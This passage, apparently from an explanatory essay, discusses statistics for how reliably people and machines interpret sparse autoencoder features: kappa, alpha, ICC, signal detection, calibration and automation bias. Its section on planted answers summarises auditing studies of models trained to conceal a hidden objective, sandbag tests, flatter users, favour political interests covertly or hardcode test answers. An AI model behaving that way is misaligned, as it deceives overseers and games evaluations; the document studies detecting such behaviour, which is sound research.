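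The readers may be equally good on both sets, but set A contains too few bad labels to show it, so its lower kappa does not show that they were careless. The usual 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0 to 0.57 in set A and from 0.63 to 0.89 in set B. The remedy is to test the readers on more bad labels rather than replace kappa with the more flattering 88%.

*Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* (Gomes, Porto and colleagues, 2014) compared the original reports on 610 breast specimens with a specialist's later review. The original pathologists and the specialist agreed on whether atypical ductal hyperplasia was present for 547 specimens (90%), but kappa was only 0.44. Both had judged it absent in 516 of those specimens. The specialist confirmed 31 of the 74 cases the original pathologists had reported.

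### Grades, larger groups and missing readings

Cohen's original kappa counts all disagreements equally. That suits categories with no order, but on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight. With quadratic weights, the weight is the square of the gap, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a four-point gap as 16. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the average observed weight to the average weight expected by chance.

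The choice between ordinary and weighted kappa can affect the score more than the readers do. Suppose two readers grade 100 features from 1 to 5, each using every grade 20 times. They give the same grade to 60 features and differ by one point on the other 40. Chance alone would produce about 20 matches, so ordinary kappa is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50. The average squared gap between their grades is 0.4, and chance would give 4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4 / 4 = 0.90. Both figures are correct, but one study's weighted kappa can't be meaningfully compared with another's ordinary kappa.

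Krippendorff's alpha follows the same pattern, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works with any number of readers, with categories, ranks or measurements, and with missing ratings. Allowing missing ratings is especially useful for features, because ten readers could share 300 features, with three readers for each, and still get a single figure. Alpha also uses everyone's pooled answers to estimate chance agreement, so a reader who says yes far more often than the others lowers alpha.

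With more than two readers, even a raw percentage needs explaining, because it can measure agreement between pairs or across the whole group. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists sorted 199 lung cancers into bands by the share of tumour cells carrying a particular protein. Any two of them chose the same band 75% of the time, but all three agreed on only 62% of the tumours. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for groups of readers, was 0.61.

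That study describes 0.61 as "substantial agreement", and Gomes and colleagues describe 0.62 as "good". Both follow a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, with breaks at 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, although Gomes and colleagues changed some of the names. The breaks are conventions, and a few dozen cases are too few to distinguish a kappa of 0.58 from one of 0.62. In Gomes and colleagues' terms, agreement between the same two readers was "poor" on set A and "good" on set B. How much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the readings. A kappa of 0.6 might be fine for labels that help people browse a collection, but worrying for a judgment about whether a model is safe to release.

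### Three studies of people reading features

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes an SAE feature in three parts: what activates it, which words it promotes when researchers increase its activation, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature active on words about cats might promote "cute" and "lovely". Two researchers experienced with SAEs rated the agent's descriptions of 40 features without seeing the agent's scores or each other's ratings.

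The researchers agreed well on how plausible the connection was, with a weighted kappa of 0.841 on a five-point scale. They agreed less well on its type, which could be Equivalent (the same concept at both ends), Shift (different concepts with a clear link) or Break (no established link). They chose the same type for 28 of the 40 features (70%), with a kappa of 0.576.

Part of the difference, though probably not all of it, arises because only the first kappa gives credit for near misses. When Liu and colleagues reduced the plausibility ratings to pass or fail, ordinary kappa was still 0.826.

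They call the agreement on types "substantial", although 0.576 is only "moderate" on the usual scale. The uncertainty matters more than the label, since with 40 features a rough 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 0.78. The two researchers also seem to have differed in how often they used each of the three types. If their rates had matched, chance agreement would have been at least one third, but the published figures imply about 0.29.

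The criteria could be causing the disagreement. One published example, a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "enacted" and "statutes", counts as a Shift. Another, which is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone", counts as Equivalent. A careful reader could defend the opposite answer in either case. This affects one of the paper's main findings, that the two ends are not equivalent in 70.7% of the 215 features it analyses. Nearly all of the non-equivalent features are Shifts, so the percentage depends on where readers draw the line between Shift and Equivalent. A table of which types the two researchers confused would show how reliable that percentage is.

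The choice of features may have raised agreement on the plausibility ratings. Liu and colleagues chose 40 features with low, middle and high scores, which gave readers plenty of clear cases at both ends. The automated plausibility scores had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two researchers' ratings. When the team had a different language model rescore the full pool of 250 features, the rank correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.65. The wider spread of scores among the 40 features probably explains some of the gap, though the researchers may also have judged more like the first model than the second model did.

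In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could stand in for human readers. Three annotators each studied the activating examples of 30 features, described each feature in a sentence, and predicted whether it would be active on 15 new texts. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did the same. Its predictions matched the annotators' 97.3% of the time on average, differing on only about 12 of each person's 450. But when the team scored each feature for how predictable it was, the annotators' scores had an average correlation of only 0.74 with the model's, and for one annotator the correlation was 0.63.

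The match rate measures agreement on single texts, many of which are easy, because a text about mortgages plainly has nothing to do with round shapes. The 0.74 measures how closely people and the model agree on the ranking of features. Scores in the study averaged about 0.92, so most features were bunched near the top, and changing one prediction out of 15 moves a feature's score by almost seven points. The match rate supports using the model to predict activity, but the 0.74 is more relevant to using the model's scores to pick out the clearest individual features.

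Jin and colleagues compared each annotator with the model but did not compare the annotators with each other. But if all three annotators read the same texts, any two must have agreed on at least 94% of them, because each differed from the model too rarely for the two to disagree more often.

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored features without using labels. A reader sees five snippets, of which four activate a feature to a similar degree and one doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A feature's score is the reader's accuracy on it, so a feature can score well even if nobody can put its meaning into words. Paulo and Belrose were the human readers themselves, and their accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features from a small open model, and 78% when the snippets came from the feature's strongest activations.

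Two people each completed three to five trials on each of 40 features, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. Scores from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. A correlation of 0.87 is high given that a feature's score can take only a few values after so few trials. It shows that the two people tended to find the same features easy or hard, but not that they would have given those features the same label.

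A correlation also ignores any constant difference between readers. If one reader grades three features 1, 2 and 3 and another grades them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect although they never give a feature the same grade. Similarly, the human readers here mostly found features easier than Claude did, and that gap had no effect on the correlation.

All three studies had only two or three human readers, as did Kim and colleagues' study of labels. Elmore and colleagues had 115 pathologists, enough to estimate how much one typically differs from another. Nobody can yet make that estimate for interpretability researchers. The two readers in Paulo and Belrose's study had also designed the test, so they may have agreed more than newcomers would.

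### Running an agreement study

A team with a few weeks to spare could reasonably run a study with five readers and 160 features. These numbers and the procedure below are suggestions.

1. **Choose enough hard cases.** At least a quarter of the features should have no clear pattern or a label that doesn't fit. Otherwise the result will look like set A. Rare categories need extra cases too. Gomes and colleagues found a kappa of 0.22 for one rare lesion, but the original reports contained only five examples of it.
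2. **Keep the readings independent.** Each reader works alone, in a different random order, without seeing machine scores or anyone else's answers.
3. **Repeat some readings.** Two months later, each reader gets 40 of the same features again, mixed with new ones and without their old notes.
4. **Vary the evidence.** For another 40 features, give each reader a different random selection of activating examples.
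5. **Publish the full table of answers.** Report agreement for each category separately, then kappa with an interval.

The fourth step borrows from the tuberculosis study, where the team had four films of each person. This let Yerushalmy separate mistakes in reading a film from faults in the film itself, such as a shadow hidden behind a rib. A selection of snippets can also hide things, as the ten sentences in the BERT study did. If readers agree when they share snippets but not when they have different ones, the disagreement comes from the snippets.

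Agreement is easy to calculate separately for each category. The two readers gave 18 "doesn't fit" answers in set A. Six of those were on features that both readers rejected, so agreement on bad labels was 6 / 18, or 33%. Agreement on good labels was 170 / 182, or 93%. These two figures describe the readers better than either 88% or 0.27 does.

To estimate a 95% interval for kappa, a computer can draw 160 features at random from the study, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Each draw should keep all the readings of a feature together, since they are not separate pieces of evidence. Four times as many features make the interval about half as wide, so 160 would narrow the uncertainty in Liu and colleagues' kappa of 0.576 from about 0.2 either way to about 0.1. The interval reflects only chance in which features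 were studied, so adding features can't show how a different group of readers would have done.

When labels are free text, someone first has to decide whether "overdue things" and "things past a time limit" are the same answer. People can disagree about this too, so at least two people should judge it, without knowing who wrote which label.

### What low agreement can mean

Suppose half the readers label feature 4017, the invented feature for things past a time limit, "expired documents" and the other half write something broader. The repeat readings help show why they disagree.

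If readers disagree with one another but each gives the same answers two months later, they are consistently following different rules. Perhaps some name only what they saw, while others look for the most general description that fits. The criteria are then the likely problem, and a sentence in the rubric about how broad a label should be might fix it. If one reader says yes much more often than the rest, that also suggests the readers are following different rules.

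If beginners change their own answers more often than experienced readers do, they probably need more practice. But practice may not help much. In Elmore and colleagues' study, pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw 20 or more. Some of that gap may come from who chooses to specialize.

If experienced readers with clear criteria still disagree and change their minds, the case may have no right answer among the available categories. Elmore and colleagues describe breast lesions as a continuum that doctors divide with boundaries, and some lesions will fall on a boundary no matter how well doctors read them. A feature can also lie between two labels, or mix two concepts so thoroughly that neither label is right.

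When readers disagree about a feature, they should first get more evidence by testing the rival labels on new sentences or steering the feature. If they still disagree, they should record "no agreed reading" and list the rival labels. Forcing a majority vote would hide the disagreement that the study found.

Discussion can raise agreement without settling who was right. The thirteen British and Irish specialists had a higher kappa after two meetings, and they came to use the word "atypia" more consistently. But the study included only patients whose later tissue samples were benign and whose next yearly mammogram was normal, so the patients' outcomes could not show whether the specialists were using the word correctly.

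## Checking readers against known answers

Readers can agree and still be wrong, so a test of their accuracy needs an answer key that doesn't come from the readers taking it. Interpretability researchers can choose from five kinds of answer key.

| Answer key | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | Whether a reader follows the field's conventions | The experts may share a mistake |
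| Published explanations | Whether a reader reaches the same conclusion as earlier researchers | The explanation may be incomplete, or the reader may remember it |
| Automated scores | Whether a language model can use a label to predict activity | The score depends on the scorer and the test items |
| Intervention results | Whether a reader can predict what a change to the network does | It covers effects only, sometimes under unnatural conditions |
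| Planted answers | Whether a reader finds a property that somebody built in | Planted properties may be easier or harder to find than natural ones |

Consensus is the weakest of these as a test of truth. The answer key in Kim and colleagues' study of labels was even weaker, because it was based mainly on one author's readings.

### Published explanations

A published explanation can be a faulty answer key, even though researchers may have spent months on it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used six published circuit analyses to test an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The circuits consist mostly of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. The agent ran experiments on each part and described its role, and a second model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the published ones.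 The agent did fairly well, but when the team looked into the disagreements, they found that the published explanation was sometimes wrong.

Earlier researchers had called one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word just before. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42%. The name may still suit the narrow task they were studying, finishing sentences like "John gave a drink to" with the right name. But if an examiner treated "previous-token head" as the correct answer, a student who rejected it would be marked wrong for a good observation.

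Another problem is that the agent may answer from memory. When the team asked Claude about the best-known of these circuits without letting it run experiments, it listed individual heads and their roles. Its ordinary reports had given little sign of this knowledge, since it never mentioned recognizing the task and mostly used its own terms. To test whether it was relying on memory, the team mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once more than about 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so the agent did use the evidence. Accuracy hardly fell at milder levels, so the agent may also have relied on memory. Students may have read about the famous circuits too, so an examiner can't treat a correct answer about one as proof of skill.

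Comparing conclusions also doesn't show how someone reached them. A simpler system that read one fixed batch of results and ran no follow-up experiments matched the published explanations about as often as the agent that formed and tested hypotheses.

### Automated scores

Automated scoring tests a label against the feature's actual activity instead of relying on human opinion. In detection, a language model is given the label and predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked words match the label. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates on each word.

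A useful key should give the same label roughly the same mark each time. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this by scoring the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = B / (B + W),

where B is the variance between features and W is the variance in the same feature's score from one run to another. If every feature keeps its score, the ICC is 1. If the differences between features are all noise, it is about 0. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor. Detection was the most stable score overall, with these results on two models:

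| What changed between runs | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Collection of text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Language model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The random draw therefore affected a feature's detection score much more than the choice of labeller did. Averages hid this effect. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text, even though individual features changed rank. The ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

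Some of the variation between collections may be real, because a feature for programming errors should score higher on code than on Wikipedia. But the ICC was also poor between two general collections of web text. An examiner might therefore be able to use detection scores to compare two groups of readers over many features and several draws, but can't use a score to tell one student that one label failed.

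Repeating a test won't expose a flaw that is present every time. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such a flaw in fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia. The software marks only the strongly active words in activating texts, but marks a fixed and usually larger number of words in the others. For a GPT-2 SAE, activating texts averaged 1.9 marks and the others 3.6. A rule that counted the marks, without using the label, got 96.9% right, averaged over the two kinds of text, while language models given the labels got 83.8%. The rule had an unfair advantage because it used the known number of marks in the non-activating texts. A version without that information still got 90.2% on 500 new features, against 84.4% for the language models.

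The flaw may have done little harm in practice. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of the one original scorer still available barely changed, so that scorer had apparently not been counting marks. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong. Still, 84% accuracy is not strong evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label does better. Shuffling the labels is a simple control. On texts without these cues, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.33 on average when it was given the right labels, and at 0.01 when it was given shuffled ones. Examiners could run the same control on labels written by people.

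A high score can be good evidence that a label fits a feature without being evidence that the network learned anything, which may be what a researcher cares about. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, fuzzing scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models, but the gap was wider in smaller models. The labels for the random copies may well have been accurate, since many of those features responded to only one word or a few, as in Anthropic's 2023 control experiment.

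### The experts who scored below the machines

In the SPAR research programme in autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared experts' labels with automated ones. They first checked the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, gave to the first 50 features of an SAE on Gemma 2. By their criteria, 19 of the 50 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the model's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One label used 89 words to list days and times, though "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough.

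They then built an agent that worked more like a human researcher. It could look at weaker examples, write sentences to test a hypothesis, steer the model and revise its label. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. For comparison, interpretability researchers wrote labels using Neuronpedia, where they tested prompts and steered the features. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all the labels for 27 features.

| | Experts' labels | Agent's labels | Delphi's labels |
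|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding score | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features on which these labels did best | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The embedding score uses numerical representations of meaning instead of a language model's verdict. The study's summary slightly exaggerates the gap between experts and machines because it compares the experts' 58% on detection with the machines' averages of 82% and 84%. The experts' average was 67.6%. On detection alone, the experts scored 23 points below the agent and 27 below Delphi, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

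Either the experts wrote worse labels, or the scorer gave their labels lower scores for including qualifications. Parkhamchuk and Payne favour the second explanation, and one of their examples supports it strongly. Delphi's label for feature 1 was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which said the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

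Delphi's near-perfect score implies that almost all the activating texts in the test contained "so far". The expert's label covers that phrase, so anyone who understood the label should have classified those texts correctly too. The scorer must have misapplied the label, perhaps by accepting texts that merely contained "so" or "to".

Other examples are less clear. For feature 11, the expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That label scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the texts that activate the feature. The expert's label lost points because it described what the feature predicts rather than what activates it, not because it was too careful. For feature 7, the expert described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and the label scored 30.5%, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that this label was accurate when they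 tested it by hand. But the scorer mostly chose the wrong texts, which could have happened because the label was confusing or because the scorer misapplied it.

The embedding scores also suggest that the problem lay with the scorer. The experts' labels came within two points of the automated ones on that measure, but should have done badly if the experts had often named the wrong concept. The same language model also wrote and scored the automated labels, and its own phrasing may have been easier for it to apply.

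However, the claim that the experts' labels were better rests on the team's own criteria and judgment. A label that a capable language model can't apply may also be hard for a person to apply. The scorer probably accounts for a good part of the gap, but three examples are too few to tell how much.

Two easy tests would help. One is to delete the qualifications from the experts' labels and score them again. The other is to give all three sets of labels to people who have never seen the features and ask them to do the detection task. If people did well with the experts' labels, the problem would be the scorer, but if they also did badly, it would be the labels.

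Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that many SAE features are too messy for any short label, so every method is close to the highest score possible. The best score that any method achieved on each feature is evidence for this. It averaged 92% for features concentrated on one word and 77% for the most diffuse. The experts' low scores are poor evidence for it, because two machines scored far higher.

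On one feature, the agent tested four theories, then spent 45 attempts rewording the label for a 2% gain without investigating further. It also rarely used steering, which did not improve its score. A teacher who graded students on detection scores would probably train them into the same habits.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Intervention results can serve as an answer key without an expert or a scoring model. A reader predicts how a change to the network will affect its output, someone makes the change, and the actual output shows whether the prediction was correct.

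Haklay and colleagues used this idea to check groups of attention heads. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's output. The team swapped every pair within five circuits and calculated how much closer each head was to its own group than to the others, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups were therefore much better than chance, though not sharply separated. An examiner could score a student's grouping this way, even for a circuit that nobody has published.

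Steering provides a similar test for labels. A reader who has labelled feature 4017, the invented feature for things past a time limit, could predict what will happen when it is forced up while the model describes a new library card. The reader would choose from four results: the card has lapsed, the card is lost, the card belongs to someone else, or nothing changes. This test would give credit to a reader who correctly labelled a feature like number 11, which mainly affects the next word. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined were of this kind.

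However, the answer key can't distinguish between two labels that predict the same effect. A strong intervention may also push the network into states it never reaches on its own. The SPAR agent got usable text only at moderate steering strengths, and gibberish at higher ones.

### Planted answers

In an auditing game, organizers train a model to have a hidden property and ask investigators to find it. The organizers know the answer because they built it in. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

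In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, roughly to get high scores from the system that rates its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The tools they used included SAEs. The result shows that people can find a planted objective, but four teams and one model are too few to give a success rate. People who know the answer also can't play the same game again.

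*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a blue team could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. The blue team knew that some models might be sandbagging, but not which. In 160 person-hours, it classified one of the five correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three honest models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

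In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They told the investigator that there was a behaviour to find, and counted a run as a success if any of its ten guesses was right.

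| Game | What the investigators had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | The hidden objective of one model | 3 of 4 teams found it |
| Taylor and colleagues | Which of five models were sandbagging | 1 of 5 models right, then 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The hidden behaviour in each of 56 models | 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |

SAEs gave the AI investigator little help on average, but they mattered in some cases. For one model biased against AI regulation, they raised successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. In other cases the investigator had good evidence but misread it. One model cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers. Its SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew steadily more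 excited over a conversation. Summaries of its conversations described this, but the investigator called it sycophancy. Human readers can make the same mistakes, and planted answers are a good way to catch them.

Planted cases may not resemble natural ones. Organizers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a small, specialized set of texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this leaves unusually obvious traces. An AI investigator could identify what 33 such models had learned by comparing their activations with the original models' on unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many kinds of data, so it should leave weaker, more scattered traces.

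Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that each version of a quirk showed up about equally often in the models' answers, but tools that read the models' internal activity found the quirk easily in some versions and hardly at all in others. Blending the quirk into the model's ordinary training, which is more realistic, often made it harder to find. Training a fresh model to imitate one with the quirk usually made the quirk much harder to find.

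Planting a rule unrealistically can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that an earlier team had trained to follow hidden rules, for example about which cars to buy. The training had damaged other abilities, and the models' chat quality was 86% of the original model's. When they planted the same rules by a gentler method, the logit lens, a common tool, became better at revealing the rule in the models that recovered most. The logit lens translates a model's internal activity into the words it makes more likely, so it may work poorly on a model that has lost some of its fluency.

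A planted test may therefore be too easy or too hard, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. An examiner can reduce the risk by planting each property in several ways and reporting each set of results separately. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest training method and 22.2% for the hardest. Whichever method is used, whoever plants a property already has a name for it, so these tests can't show how readers handle a concept that nobody has named.

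### Separating skill from threshold

The sandbagging game included honest models, so it could show whether investigators would wrongly accuse one. The other two games couldn't show this because there was always something to find. An investigator who suspects every model will catch all the dishonest ones, so a test needs honest models to distinguish this from skill.

Suppose two readers, Ana and Ben, check a mix of good and bad labels. Ana flags 90% of the bad labels but also 40% of the good ones. Ben flags 70% of the bad labels and 16% of the good ones. Ana looks better if we count only the bad labels each reader caught.

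Signal detection theory separates a reader's ability from the reader's threshold. It assumes that every label gives the reader some impression of being wrong, and that these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for good labels and one for bad. The reader flags a label when the impression is stronger than the threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves:

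d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% (z = 1.28) | 70% (z = 0.52) |
| False-alarm rate | 40% (z = −0.25) | 16% (z = −0.99) |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Threshold, relative to the midpoint between the peaks | 0.51 below | 0.24 above |
| Labels judged correctly if half are bad | 75% | 77% |
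| Labels judged correctly if one in ten is bad | 63% | 83% |

Ana and Ben are almost equally good at telling good labels from bad, but Ana needs less evidence before she flags a label as bad. Her threshold would suit a safety check in which someone re-examines every flagged label, and Ben's would suit a large public collection. Further training might raise either reader's d′, but telling Ana to require more evidence would only move her threshold toward Ben's.

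The best threshold also depends on how common bad labels are. Take a reader with a d′ of 1.5 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If half the labels are bad, the best threshold is the midpoint, where the reader misses 23% of the bad labels and wrongly flags 23% of the good ones. If a proportion p of the labels is bad, the best threshold moves up from the midpoint by

ln((1 − p) / p) / d′.

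If one label in ten is bad, that is ln 9 / 1.5, or about 1.5 standard deviations. With the same skill as before, the reader now wrongly flags only 1% of good labels but misses 76% of bad ones.

A test can overstate how well a reader catches problems at work if it has a larger share of problem cases than ordinary work does. About one-third of the cases in radiologists' practice sets are cancers, while screening finds cancer in around one woman in a hundred. A reader who requires more evidence at work because cancer is rare there will miss a larger share of cancers than on the practice set. Someone who checks AI models for hidden objectives could face the same problem if most models have none.

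Counting mistakes equally is often wrong. If one label in ten is bad, and missing a bad label is nine times as harmful as wrongly flagging a good one, the best threshold moves back to the midpoint. Examiners should therefore tell readers how harmful each kind of mistake is. They should also run one session in which problems are common and another in which they are rare, and report hits and false alarms separately for each session.

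### Guessing and confidence

Examiners also need to know what a reader could score without understanding the feature. In the picture test that Borowski and colleagues used, people see examples that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then choose between two photographs, so guessing should give 50%. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information. On one network, 62 people still got 60.0% right, and on another, 46 people got 53.6%.

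People could choose the right answer by elimination. If the weakly activating images are all of corn, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer, whatever the unit represents. Subtracting what people scored without useful images reversed an earlier comparison between two networks. People had scored 83% on one network and 80% on the other, but they had improved by about 23 points on the first and 27 on the second.

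Colin and colleagues designed their main study so that people could not answer by elimination. They analysed responses from 377 people, who saw images and heat maps for features from six vision networks. Some clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

People's confidence in their descriptions was a poor guide to quality. Its rank correlation was 0.34 with how well the description fitted the feature's images, and 0.30 with how closely different people's descriptions agreed. People were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, which came last on both the clicking task and agreement. Another neural network scored how well the descriptions fitted, so the correlation with fit may be low partly because of that measure, rather than because people misjudged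 their own descriptions.

A rating of 4 out of 5 can't be right or wrong, but a percentage can be checked. Suppose a reader gives 20 labels, each with 90% confidence, and the answer key shows that 13 are correct. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and result, the measure from the practice course. Each correct label contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and each incorrect one contributes (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81:

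(13 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.29.

That is worse than the 0.25 this reader would have scored by saying 50% every time, so the reader's confidence was misleading, even though most of the labels were correct.

Because the reader gave the same confidence, 90%, every time, the score splits into two parts. The reader was right 65% of the time, so the gap between confidence and accuracy contributes (0.90 − 0.65)² = 0.0625. The remaining 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 is what the reader would have scored by saying 65% every time.

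Twenty labels are enough to show that this reader is overconfident, because someone who was right 90% of the time would get 13 or fewer correct in only about one in 400 such tests. But the reader's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so twenty labels are too few to show what confidence the reader should have stated.

Lowering every confidence to 65% would fix the calibration but wouldn't show which labels to trust. Suppose the reader had instead given 90% to ten labels, nine of them correct, and 40% to the other ten, four of them correct. The total would still be 13 correct out of 20, but the Brier score would fall to 0.165, and a colleague would know which ten labels to check first.

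## Keeping readings independent and combining them

A colleague who checks a doubtful label helps most by reading the feature before seeing the label. If the colleague sees the label first and thinks it looks reasonable, they may only repeat the first reader's mistake.

Suppose three readers answer a yes-or-no question about a feature, and each is right 70% of the time. Their mistakes are independent if one reader's mistake makes the others no more likely to be wrong. In that case, the majority is right whenever all three readers are right or exactly two are:

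0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, or 78.4%.

If all three readers follow the same suggestion, and it is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, so the second and third readings do not improve accuracy.

Copying also makes unanimous answers look more convincing than they are. Three independent readers who are each right 70% of the time are all right 34.3% of the time and all wrong 2.7% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time. Readers who copy one suggestion always agree, but they are still right only 70% of the time.

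Voting can even reduce accuracy. If misleading evidence makes each reader right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. The ten sentences in the BERT study could mislead readers in this way even if the readers never spoke to each other.

### Suggestions, blind spots and paid readers

Radiologists now often read scans with a software suggestion on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists, using 50 mammograms. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had supplied them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

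| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a test without wrong suggestions would not have shown the value of experience. Adding more readers would not have fixed the problem. If three inexperienced radiologists each choose the right category 19.8% of the time, at least two of them will choose it for only about 10% of mammograms.

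The radiologists all saw an AI suggestion on every mammogram, so the study can't show how they would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the study's figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. Radiologists might also trust a real system more if it made fewer mistakes.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include a comparison without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to protect readers,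 though the mammography results suggest the protection is incomplete. Few interpretability researchers have a senior radiologist's years of practice with feedback, so they should probably expect AI to sway them.

Readers can also miss the same thing without any suggestion. Drew and colleagues (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, a familiar task. The last case contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for this effect, in which people concentrating on one task often overlook something obvious that they weren't looking for.

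A reader checking whether "expired documents" fits twenty snippets could miss that all twenty come from the same website just as easily as the radiologists missed the gorilla. Unlike the gorilla, which had no bearing on the search for nodules, the shared website could matter to the label. If each of three independent readers has a one-in-six chance of noticing it, there is a 42% chance that at least one does, but only a 7% chance that two or more do. A majority vote would usually discard the observation, so readers need a place to record oddities that is not subject to the vote.

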